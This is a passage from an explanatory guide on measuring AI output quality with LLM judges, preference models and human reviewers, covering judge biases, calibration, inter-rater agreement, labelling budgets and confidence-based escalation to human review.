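CLM, which picks an answer by comparing numerical representations of the texts, did little better than guessing. The preference model beat the two judges by a wide margin, but the judges were at a disadvantage. They had at most 64 tokens per reply, too few to reason at length, and both are open models from 2025. The best judges of late 2026 would probably do much better.

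Specialised tests show bigger gaps. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which plants errors in formal mathematical proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 52% to 78% of the time and GPT-5.2 34% to 52%, depending on the kind of error. On *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which mixes text and images, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66% to 75%, compared with over 90% for people. All four models date from 2025. By contrast, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to grade answers to factual recall questions, and the model's grades matched human grades 90% to 93% of the time.

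Errors in a benchmark's labels also make its scores less reliable. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, two language models decided which answers were accurate, and people only spot-checked the results. A rater that makes the same mistakes as those models gets credit for them. None of these scores measures how well a rater would grade the shop's refund replies, so the shop would have to test that on its own labelled examples.

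### What sways a verdict

Here, a bias is an error in which something irrelevant to quality pushes the verdict in a consistent direction. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test called JudgeBiasBench to measure twelve such biases. They started with pairs of answers that people had already compared, then gave the worse answer an irrelevant advantage or the better one an irrelevant label. For most types of bias, another model confirmed that the better answer was still better. They then counted how many of a rater's correct verdicts became wrong.

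Across all twelve types, the LLM judges lost between 10.2% and 42.4% of their correct verdicts. The preference models lost between 11.4% and 26.6% on the nine types that apply to them. The table gives the results for two judges and one preference model, all from 2025.

| Change to the pair | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (judge) | Qwen3-8B (judge) | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (preference model) |
|---|---|---|---|
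| Worse answer is longer | 11.2% | 41.2% | 15.5% |
| Worse answer cites an authority | 3.1% | 12.9% | 3.6% |
| Worse answer has prettier formatting | 22.1% | 22.4% | 20.4% |
| Worse answer sounds more certain | 5.9% | 17.7% | 6.3% |
| Worse answer flatters or agrees with the user | 8.1% | 26.9% | 13.7% |
| Worse answer has a more emotional tone | 5.5% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| Worse answer adds figures and jargon | 1.7% | 12.5% | 7.9% |
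| Better answer opens by stating a gender | 10.3% | 21.7% | 15.2% |
| Better answer opens by stating a race | 12.7% | 29.5% | 21.1% |
| Prompt claims that most people prefer the worse answer | 19.5% | 21.7% | – |
| "Wait, let me think" appears before the worse answer | 11.9% | 7.1% | – |
| Worse answer comes first | 9.6% | 45.8% | – |
| Overall | 10.2% | 22.2% | 11.4% |

For the strongest raters, these figures overstate the harm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. Much of its 10.2% is probably inconsistency on close pairs. Qwen3-8B changed 766 verdicts from right to wrong and 303 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell by about 10 points, which looks much more like real bias.

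Accuracy on ordinary pairs poorly predicts how many correct verdicts a preference model will lose after the changes. Two of the models were right about 83% of the time before the changes, so a team choosing between them on a leaderboard would see no difference, but one then lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23.3%.

The effect of answer order is the easiest to deal with. In Nandakishore's tests, Qwen3-8B changed its verdict on 22% of items when the answers swapped places. The preference model changed its verdict on 0.2%, because it scores each answer separately. Evaluators who use a judge can run every pair in both orders and accept only verdicts that stay the same, though this requires twice as many runs.

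Recent tests give less support to another old worry, that judges favour answers from their own model family. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), judges from three companies graded the same five models. One judge was consistently about 2.4 points stricter than the others, but after adjusting for strictness, no judge gave its own family more than about 1 extra point. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) estimates the advantage at 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The judges in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* had reference answers and detailed rubrics, so judges could still favour their own family when grading is a matter of taste.

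Newer judges have other weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues gave three 2026 judges pairs of answers with the same content, so the right verdict was a tie, but one answer in each pair also displayed source labels and evidence blocks. GPT-5.5 picked that answer 85.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so about half the time. Source labels alone produced most of the effect, so extra length didn't explain it.

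### When a correction does harm

Under the strictest instructions to ignore citations, the three judges stopped picking worse answers for their citations, but they became worse at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. Zhao and colleagues tested pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion but one left out a step of the reasoning. People reliably preferred the complete answer, while judges under strict instructions called many of these pairs ties. The judges still recognised clearly wrong answers at least 93% of the time, so a test using only right and wrong answers would have missed this problem.

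Splitting the work into two calls avoided most of the loss. The first call rewrote both answers as plain records without citation styling, and the second compared the records. This procedure picked the more complete answer in at least 96.5% of the pairs.

Statistical corrections have a deeper problem, which Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set out in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* The usual approach adds a length term to the Bradley-Terry model. If q is an answer's true quality and x its length, the chance that the judge picks A is the logistic function of

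(q_A − q_B) + c(x_A − x_B)

where c measures the judge's taste for length. Fitting this to the judge's choices is supposed to reveal c, which the evaluator can then remove. But adding any multiple of x to every answer's quality, and subtracting the same multiple from c, leaves every prediction unchanged. If long answers keep winning, the judge may be biased towards length or the long answers may be better, and the comparisons fit both explanations equally well. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't help at all.

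The software still reports a value for c because it has a built-in assumption that quality and length are unrelated. How well the correction works depends on how well that assumption holds. The correction helped on LLMBar, a test set whose worse answers look attractive on the surface, but it hurt on SummEval and Nectar, where longer answers tend to be better, because it lowered the scores of answers that were longer for good reason. In simulations, it began to do harm once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

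An evaluator can get the missing information in two ways. They can have people score at least ten answers and check whether the correction brings the judge closer to the human scores. They can also write a short and a long version of the same content. Quality then stays fixed while length changes, so any difference in the judge's choices must come from length.

Length bias also depends on the judge. Xu and colleagues tested 15 judges on sets of 30 answers whose true quality they controlled. For five cheap judges that were competent but biased, the correction added 20 to 32 percentage points to the share of the five best answers they found. It made no difference for frontier models, which had no such bias. But GPT-5.5 favors citations, which suggests that the lack of length bias may not extend to other kinds of presentation.

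### Judges that go out of date

A fine-tuned judge learns from the answers that existed when it was trained. To simulate the passage of time, Singh and colleagues sorted language models into a weaker, mostly older group and a stronger, mostly newer one. They trained judges on the weaker group's answers to competition mathematics problems, then tested them on answers from both groups. In all nine combinations of judge and training method, the judges were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on those answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

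The results suggest that the old judges lost accuracy because they were trained on weaker models' answers, rather than because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers were usually more accurate on those than on the weaker models' answers. They also graded the older answers about as well as the old judges had, so past results may still be reproducible after a judge is replaced. Training an old judge further on new answers also recovered much of the lost accuracy.

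New questions hurt the judges' performance more than new models did. Nearly all the judges did worse on questions that weren't in their training data, by as much as 10 points. The right size for today's judges may be different, since all the models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025. But the shop should at least recheck its judge whenever it changes the model behind its assistant or starts selling something new.

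### Good ranking, bad probabilities

A scorer can rank answers correctly and still give the wrong probability that a person prefers one to another. For example, multiplying every score by 10 changes the scores of the two refund replies from 1.2 and 0.4 to 12 and 4. The ranking stays the same, so accuracy does too, but the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A rises from 69% to 99.97%.

Training can stretch scores in this way. Most pairs have only one label, and a large network can learn to predict nearly all of its training pairs correctly. It can then keep lowering the loss by widening the gaps between scores. A correct prediction with a gap of 0.8 has a loss of 0.37, and one with a gap of 8 has a loss of 0.0003. On new pairs, where the model is sometimes wrong, the wide gaps make its predictions overconfident.

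The usual way to correct a model's confidence is to divide every score difference by one number, called a temperature, chosen so that the resulting probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. In Nandakishore's study, CLM's average confidence was 24 to 40 percentage points higher than its accuracy. Dividing by a temperature of about 20 reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 6 points or less on every test set. It didn't change any verdicts, so CLM's accuracy was still close to chance.

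Accuracy and calibration often improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports three models of the same size with accuracies of 70%, 81% and 91% and calibration errors of 27%, 11% and 5%, respectively. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found a strong but imperfect correlation between the two across preference models, so a high benchmark score suggests good calibration but doesn't replace checking it.

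Good calibration on average can also hide errors about particular people. The score that gave short replies a 58% chance was perfectly calibrated for the shop's customers as a whole, but the true figure was 10% for those who wanted detail.

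## How good are the human labels?

Every accuracy figure for a machine rater depends on the labels used to test it. Suppose the shop's reviewers judge 90% of answers correctly, its LLM judge gets 95% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The reviewers and the judge will agree on 86% of answers (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). A team that treats the reviewers' labels as the truth will report that the judge is 86% accurate, although the judge makes half as many mistakes as the reviewers.

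A reference label is therefore a measurement, and the shop needs some idea of how far it can be wrong.

### Agreement and luck

The usual first step is to have two people label the same outputs and count how often they agree. The agreement rate can be misleading when most outputs pass. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 answers, each passes 900, and they agree on 850.

| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails | Total |
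|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 825 | 75 | 900 |
| First reviewer fails | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers agreed on 85% of the 1,000 answers, only about three percentage points more than expected by chance. Each reviewer failed 100 answers, but they had only 25 of those in common. If both had picked their 100 failures at random, they would have agreed on about 820 answers (810 passes and 10 failures).

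Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here that is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.17. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Kappa depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the raters. If the reviewers had each passed half of the answers and still agreed on 85%, kappa would be 0.70. The shop's kappa could therefore fall as its assistant improves, even if the reviewers are just as careful. For this reason, the full table is worth keeping.

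For ratings on a scale, evaluators often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the common quadratic version, a disagreement between 5 and 1 counts 16 times as much as one between 5 and 4.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used this measure on 200 conversations in which one person tries to support another. This study is the source of the range of 0.17 to 0.86 that Kim cites. The 21 questions about empathy were split into four sets, and three experts answered one set for each conversation. The weighted kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

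Other measures can make the same labels look much better. An F1 score combines false accepts and false rejects into one number, and an evaluator has to choose where to split the rating scale to calculate a two-class version. Kumar and colleagues found that a convenient split could produce an F1 of 100% on all nine questions in one set.

### Why people disagree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) recorded experts arguing about their labels, so its data show why they disagreed as well as how often. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 machine-written research proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. On the first pass, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and a language model sorted 129 of the disagreements by main cause.

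| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how closely a proposal had to answer its prompt | 5% |
| One didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They had different beliefs about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| They gave different weights to importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
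| Other | 19% |

The shares are rough, but the causes call for different remedies.

A second reader will usually catch a misreading, because two people seldom misread the same sentence in the same way. More time should also help. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

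Lack of expertise is harder to fix by adding readers. When Kumar and colleagues compared crowd workers with the experts, the median kappa was 0.33. The crowd gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. Averaging the crowd's ratings didn't close the gap, nor did giving the workers an hour of training on one set of conversations.

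It matters whose standard the experts represent. For some conversations, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of nine questions, the crowd's ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Experts may be the right people to judge whether a reply follows a theory of good listening, but ordinary customers may better predict how another customer will feel.

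Qualified annotators are sometimes hard to find, whatever the budget. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges across several languages or in languages with little training data, and found a tendency to trust the judges too much. Automatic judging is especially tempting in these languages because expert annotators are scarce, but the judges' verdicts are also least consistent there.

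Vague instructions need rewriting. In Kumar and colleagues' study, experts agreed well on whether a reply explored the other person's experiences, which usually means asking a question (median kappa 0.76). They agreed poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences (0.29), because the text gives little direct evidence of that. If the shop asks reviewers whether a reply was "appropriate", each will have to guess what the word means, and a majority vote will only give the most common guess. Asking whether the reply stated the correct refund deadline would work better.

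Differences of taste will remain after all of this. Two researchers who understand a proposal equally well can still disagree about whether novelty matters more than feasibility. If the operator has a policy, an evaluator can write the preferred weights into the instructions. The evaluator can also record the split, such as 60 to 40, as the result, since forcing a single answer makes the label look more certain than it is.

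Different beliefs about the facts, the largest group in the table, don't fit neatly with any of these. There may be a right answer that nobody knows yet. Baig and colleagues recommend assigning people to the narrow areas they know best, which should remove some of these disputes.

### What to ask of a machine rater

If experts agree with one another 71% of the time, the most a machine could achieve is usually higher than 71%.

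*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on professional work from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, such as slide decks and spreadsheets. An automated grader trained to imitate the experts agreed with their choices 66% of the time.

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that each expert finds the right answer with probability a, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

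a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71

This gives a = 0.82, so a perfect grader would agree with a single expert 82% of the time. For the automated grader, with accuracy g,

0.82g + 0.18(1 − g) = 0.66

and g is 0.75. On these assumptions, the machine's real disadvantage is about 7 points instead of 5. Against the majority verdict of three experts, which has fewer errors, a perfect grader would reach 92%. A target for a machine rater therefore means little unless it comes with the number of people behind each reference label.

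The assumptions may not hold. If the experts all favor attractive formatting, they will agree more often than they are right. If they disagree because their tastes differ, there is no right answer, and the calculation doesn't apply.

Kumar and colleagues' comparison seems more favourable to machines. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, had a median kappa of 0.60 with the median rating of the three experts, slightly above the 0.58 between pairs of experts. But this method favours the model somewhat, because a median of three ratings is steadier than a single rating.

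The results for individual questions are more useful than either median.

| Question | Pairs of experts | Gemini 2.5 Pro and the median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Did the supporter encourage the other person to say more? | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Did the reply offer practical advice? | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Was the language easy to understand? | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Did the supporter dismiss the other person's emotions? | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 |

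The model scored poorly on the last two questions, but probably for different reasons. The experts hardly agreed with one another on ease of understanding, so the model couldn't be expected to match them. They agreed moderately well on dismissiveness, but the model's ratings didn't match theirs. A team could use the model for the first two questions, rewrite the third and keep human raters for the fourth.

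*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared an automated grader built on GPT-4.1 with physicians. Both judged whether chatbot answers to health questions met criteria that physicians had agreed on. The grader did better than the average physician in five of the seven themes. The specific criteria probably helped, since it is easier to judge whether an answer advises calling an ambulance than which of two answers is better overall.

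Research proposals are at the other extreme. For their benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with those labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, and the other models scored within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5 scored 48% at a low reasoning setting.

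With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, and some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so small differences between models mean very little. The 77% figure also comes from clear cases, so comparing it with a model's score on ordinary cases, where the researchers agreed 53% of the time, would be wrong.

Some of the gap seems to come from different priorities. Baig and colleagues had language models compare the proposals on separate qualities. The tested models mostly chose the proposal rated higher on importance. Importance had little connection with the researchers' choices, which leaned towards novelty. So a low score here doesn't necessarily mean that a model misunderstood the proposals.

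Kim points out that high agreement doesn't establish that a judge and the human raters are measuring the same thing. For example, a judge that simply gives longer answers higher scores will agree with the raters only while the assistant's longer answers are also its better ones.

### Showing reviewers the machine's verdict

A reviewer who sees the machine's verdict first can work faster and notice more. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) gave people machine-written critiques of code. They caught about as many bugs as the critic model did alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. A critique of code typically points to a particular line, which the reader can check.

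A verdict given without reasons is riskier, because the reader has less to check. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

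Adding an explanation doesn't reliably help people judge an AI's output. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The AI systems in that study are old, but more fluent explanations from newer models could easily make the problem worse.

Whether reviewers should see the judge's verdict and reasons depends on what the label is for. If a person is settling a doubtful refund case, the judge's reasons may be worth showing, particularly if they quote the policy or the order record. If the label is part of an audit sample that measures the judge's errors, the reviewer shouldn't see the verdict. If a judge is wrong on 10% of answers and reviewers who see its verdict accept half of its mistakes, the measured error rate will be about 5%. As a compromise, reviewers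 can record their own verdict, look at the judge's, and then revise theirs if they want to, with the shop keeping both the original and the revised verdict.

Evaluators also hide which system wrote an output, so that reviewers can't favour or punish it for its origin. Hiding this completely is difficult. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left other clues in the outputs, because removing them would have changed the work being judged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

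### Rare faults and tired readers

People miss more faults when faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Reading support conversations is a different task, so the size of the effect could be quite different. But if something similar happens at the shop, its reviewers will miss a growing share of the bad answers as the assistant improves, and the measured improvement will be too large. The shop can test for this by mixing in answers it already knows are bad. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted answers, their miss rate is roughly 30%, though with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

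The evidence on fatigue is more mixed. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. But Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) found no such decline in a trial on about 1.2 million women's breast scans. Two readers examined each batch, either in the same order or in opposite orders. If readers had been missing more cancers towards the end of a batch, pairs working in opposite orders should have caught more of them, but the detection rates were almost the same.

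Limiting session length is a sensible precaution, but the shop could also check its own data. If reviewers get answers in random order and reject noticeably fewer of them late in the day, they are probably getting tired.

### One label or three

Labeling an answer a second time costs about as much as labeling a new one. Suppose the shop can afford 600 labels and 10% of its answers are bad. Suppose also that each reviewer independently catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly fails 3% of the good ones.

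| | 600 answers, one label each | 200 answers, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers missed | 20% | 10% |
| Good answers wrongly failed | 3% | 0.3% |
| Expected failure rate | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| Margin of error from sampling | ±2.5 points | ±4.0 points |

Three labels give better verdicts, but single labels give a tighter average. The reason is easiest to see when the shop averages all its labels. Let V_b be the variance between answers and V_w the variance between reviewers' labels on the same answer. With n answers and k labels on each, the variance of the average is

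(V_b + V_w/k) / n

If the total number of labels B = nk is fixed, this equals (kV_b + V_w) / B, which is smallest when k is 1. Labeling the same answers again reduces only the reviewers' noise, while labeling new answers also reduces the noise from sampling answers. Neither plan removes the reviewers' bias, so both expected failure rates in the table differ from the true 10%.

Even a team that wants only an average should have some answers labelled twice, or it won't be able to tell how noisy its labels are.

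The three-label plan also wastes money, because a third reviewer can't change the majority when the first two agree. Calling in a third only after a disagreement gives the same verdicts with an average of 2.1 labels per answer, so 600 labels would cover about 288 answers instead of 200. *HAS-Bench* uses this procedure for its judge's verdicts.

The rule for combining labels also matters. With the same three reviewers, a rule that fails an answer if anyone objects would catch 99% of the bad answers but would also fail 9% of the good ones. At the shop, 44% of the answers it failed would actually be good. That might be acceptable when screening for dangerous medical advice but is hard to justify when screening for slightly curt emails.

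Discussion is an alternative to voting, and the results from *TASTE* suggest that it can raise agreement where averaging doesn't. Among strongly confident labels, agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 59% before talking and 68% after, while averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%. Across all labels, however, agreement fell from 53% to 49%, so the gain appeared only among labels that the researchers still felt strongly about afterwards. That group had only 65 comparisons, so chance could explain much of the gain.

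Baig and colleagues checked each label against the judgment of the other pair of researchers, who hadn't taken part in the discussion. This matters because two people who have just talked will agree more, whether or not they have become more accurate. A team should also keep the original labels after settling a dispute, because the final labels don't show how much disagreement there was.

### What labels cost

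Labels differ in cost partly because hourly pay ranges from about $12 for crowd workers to as much as $500 for oncologists, but the time per label varies even more. At $12 an hour, the 8.3 cents for a TikTok comment pays for 25 seconds of work. Each expert comparison in *GDPval* took more than an hour.

Repeated sampling and labelling multiply the time needed. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded each result, making 1,980 comparisons per model. At one hour each, these would cost about $24,000 at the crowd rate of $12 an hour, which few of the professionals involved would have accepted, and $990,000 at the oncologist rate. *TASTE* needed about 90 researcher-hours of scoring and discussion to produce 92 usable pairs.

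Choosing carefully what people label can reduce the cost. *Metric Match* needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection to measure how well a judge agrees with people, and its cost model estimates a saving of up to $1,042 on one medical dataset. OpenAI's automated grader for *GDPval* is a cheaper substitute for the experts, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human comparison and don't offer automated results for every task.

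## When can a machine's verdict stand without a person?

A human review is worth paying for when the mistake it might prevent would cost more than the review. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, made this into a rule in papers from 1957 and 1970. Suppose a specialist's review costs the shop $2 and is always right, while a wrong verdict costs $20. If the LLM judge's verdict has probability p of being right, letting it stand costs 20(1 − p) dollars on average. Review is cheaper when

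20(1 − p) > 2

which means when p is below 0.9. The shop should therefore escalate any verdict with less than a 90% chance of being right. In general, the cut-off is 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, each review costs $3 ($2 for the work plus an average of $1 for mistakes), and the cut-off falls to 85%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of review vary by item, so an answer that needs a $5 check by a lawyer would get one only if confidence in the machine's verdict is below 75%. The two kinds of error can also differ in cost. If passing a bad answer costs $20 and failing a good one costs $4, the shop should pass answers with less than a 10% chance of being bad, fail those with more than a 50% chance, and pay for a $2 review in between.

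All of this requires knowing p. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The shop has only the judge's stated confidence. Suppose the judge reports 95% confidence in 1,000 verdicts, of which only 800 are right. The rule lets all 1,000 stand because errors appear to cost an average of $1 per verdict, less than the $2 for a review. The 200 wrong verdicts cost $4,000, twice the price of having people review everything. An underconfident judge also wastes money. If it reports 85% confidence in verdicts that are right 98% of the time, the shop pays $2 for each review and avoids an average of 40 cents in errors.

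The probabilities don't all have to be accurate, though. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, the decision depends only on which side of the cut-off the true probability falls. A verdict with a 93% chance of being right gets the same treatment as one with a 99% chance if both are above the cut-off.

A judge can also be perfectly calibrated and still not help the shop choose which verdicts to escalate. This happens if it is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every verdict, because its confidence is then the same whether a verdict is right or wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance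 that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and a score of 50% is no better than guessing.

### Four ways to measure confidence

The confidence measure that takes the least computation is the judge's own probability. Before an LLM judge writes "A" or "B" as its verdict, it computes a probability for each, and the evaluator can use the larger one as the confidence. Some commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, but the evaluator can ask the judge how sure it is and use this stated confidence instead.

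*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced a third measure of confidence, simulated annotators. The evaluator gives the judge a few examples of how one person chose between answers, and the judge predicts that person's choice on the new pair. The evaluator repeats this with other people's examples, typically five sets in all, and averages the predicted probabilities. Confidence is low when the simulated people disagree.

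The fourth measure is whether the verdict stays the same when the answers swap places. Two runs can only agree or disagree, so this gives two levels of confidence. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) instead averages the probabilities from the two orders. If the judge gives answer A a 95% chance when it comes first and a 25% chance when it comes second, the average is 60%, and the verdict counts as doubtful.

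The table compares these measures on two older judges. Jung and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chat instructions with human preferences. Badshah and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model, on MT-Bench. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

| Confidence measure | GPT-4 Turbo: calibration error | GPT-4 Turbo: AUROC | Qwen2.5-14B: calibration error | Qwen2.5-14B: AUROC |
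|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 21.7 | 64% | 23.4 | 70% |
| Stated confidence | 21.5 | 55% | 11.4 | 45% |
| Simulated annotators | 9.5 | 72% | 18.2 | 60% |
| Agreement after swapping | – | – | 20.4 | 68% |
| Average probability over both orders | – | – | 17.4 | 78% |

Qwen's stated confidence had the smallest calibration error but was, if anything, slightly higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones. This can happen when a model states roughly the same confidence every time and that confidence is close to its average accuracy. A team that checked only calibration would have picked the worst measure for deciding which verdicts to send to a person.

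Simulated annotators more than halved GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error, but with Qwen, the model's own probability ranked verdicts better. Each team found that its own method worked best, so the shop should compare the measures on its own labelled examples.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from simulating people. When Jung and colleagues replaced the labels in the examples with random ones, GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error still fell from 21.7 to 11.3 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from asking the model several times with different examples and averaging the results. Real labels reduced the error further and improved the ranking.

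Swapping the order of two answers corrects only for position bias. A judge biased toward long answers will still pick the longer one with high confidence, whether it appears first or second.

Newer models still have this problem. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges' confidence considerably overstated how often they were right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 frontier models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence by the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Two models did better than the human tester, but the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. Answering a question is a different task from judging an answer, but there is little reason to expect judging to be easier.

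Some teams train a separate estimator of the judge's confidence instead of relying on the confidence it reports. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) estimates confidence from the judge's activations with a small linear model. This takes no extra model calls but requires access to the activations. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains its estimator directly to rank verdicts that people agree with above those they don't.

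### Trust or Escalate, step by step

Even with a good confidence measure, the shop still has to decide where to put the threshold. *Trust or Escalate* gives a five-step procedure for choosing it from human labels, with a guarantee about how often the accepted verdicts will agree with people.

1. People label a calibration set, which had 500 pairs of answers in the main experiments.
2. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence for every pair.
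3. The evaluator starts with a very high threshold, then counts the verdicts at or above it and how many of those disagree with the reference labels.
4. From the two counts, the evaluator calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement.
5. If the bound is within the target, the evaluator lowers the threshold slightly and repeats steps 3 and 4. Once the bound exceeds the target, the evaluator goes back to the last threshold that passed.

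The bound allows for luck in the calibration set. If n verdicts are above the threshold and k of them disagree with people, the bound is the largest rate R for which

P(k or fewer disagreements among n verdicts, if the true rate is R) ≥ δ

where δ, the error level, is the risk of a misleading calibration set that the evaluator is willing to take.

Suppose 200 of the shop's calibration outputs are above the threshold, the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them, the target is at most 10% disagreement and δ is 0.1. The observed rate is 6%. If the true rate were 8.8%, there would be a 10% chance of seeing 12 or fewer disagreements, so the bound is 8.8% and the threshold passes. The threshold would also pass with 14 disagreements but fail with 15, even though 15 out of 200 is only 7.5%.

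The shop now lowers the threshold, which adds 50 outputs, 9 of them disagreements. The total is now 21 disagreements in 250 outputs. That rate, 8.4%, still looks acceptable, but the bound has risen to 11.1%, so the shop returns to the previous threshold.

A small calibration set limits what the method can certify. With the same δ, certifying a 10% target takes 22 verdicts with no disagreements, a 5% target takes 45, and a 1% target takes 230.

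The target applies to the average over all accepted verdicts, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that Chow's rule would accept each one. The judge was wrong on 18% of those extra 50 outputs, so accepting them would cost an average of $3.60 each, more than the $2 cost of a review. If the first 200 outputs had contained no disagreements, the method would have accepted all 250, including those 50. A team that knows what its errors cost should therefore also check the error rate just above the threshold.

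To save money, Jung and colleagues arrange several judges in a cascade. They set the threshold for a second, stronger judge using the calibration outputs on which the first isn't confident enough, and so on. They divide the error level equally among the judges, so with three judges and a δ of 0.1, each gets 0.033. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The chance that at least one judge misses the target is at most 3 × 0.033, or about 0.1. The smaller error level makes each test harder to pass because it raises the bound. For 12 disagreements out of 200, the bound rises from 8.8% to just under 10%.

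### What it achieved with older models

Jung and colleagues ran their main tests with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, in that order. The first task used TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts, and the target was 90% agreement with the human majority. They repeated the test 1,000 times with different random calibration sets.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
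| GPT-4 Turbo, accepted at 90% confidence or more | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, threshold set from the observed rate without the bound | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The bound reduces coverage only slightly here. A threshold that just meets the target on the calibration set has about an even chance of missing it on new outputs, and the bound corrects for this by making the threshold slightly stricter.

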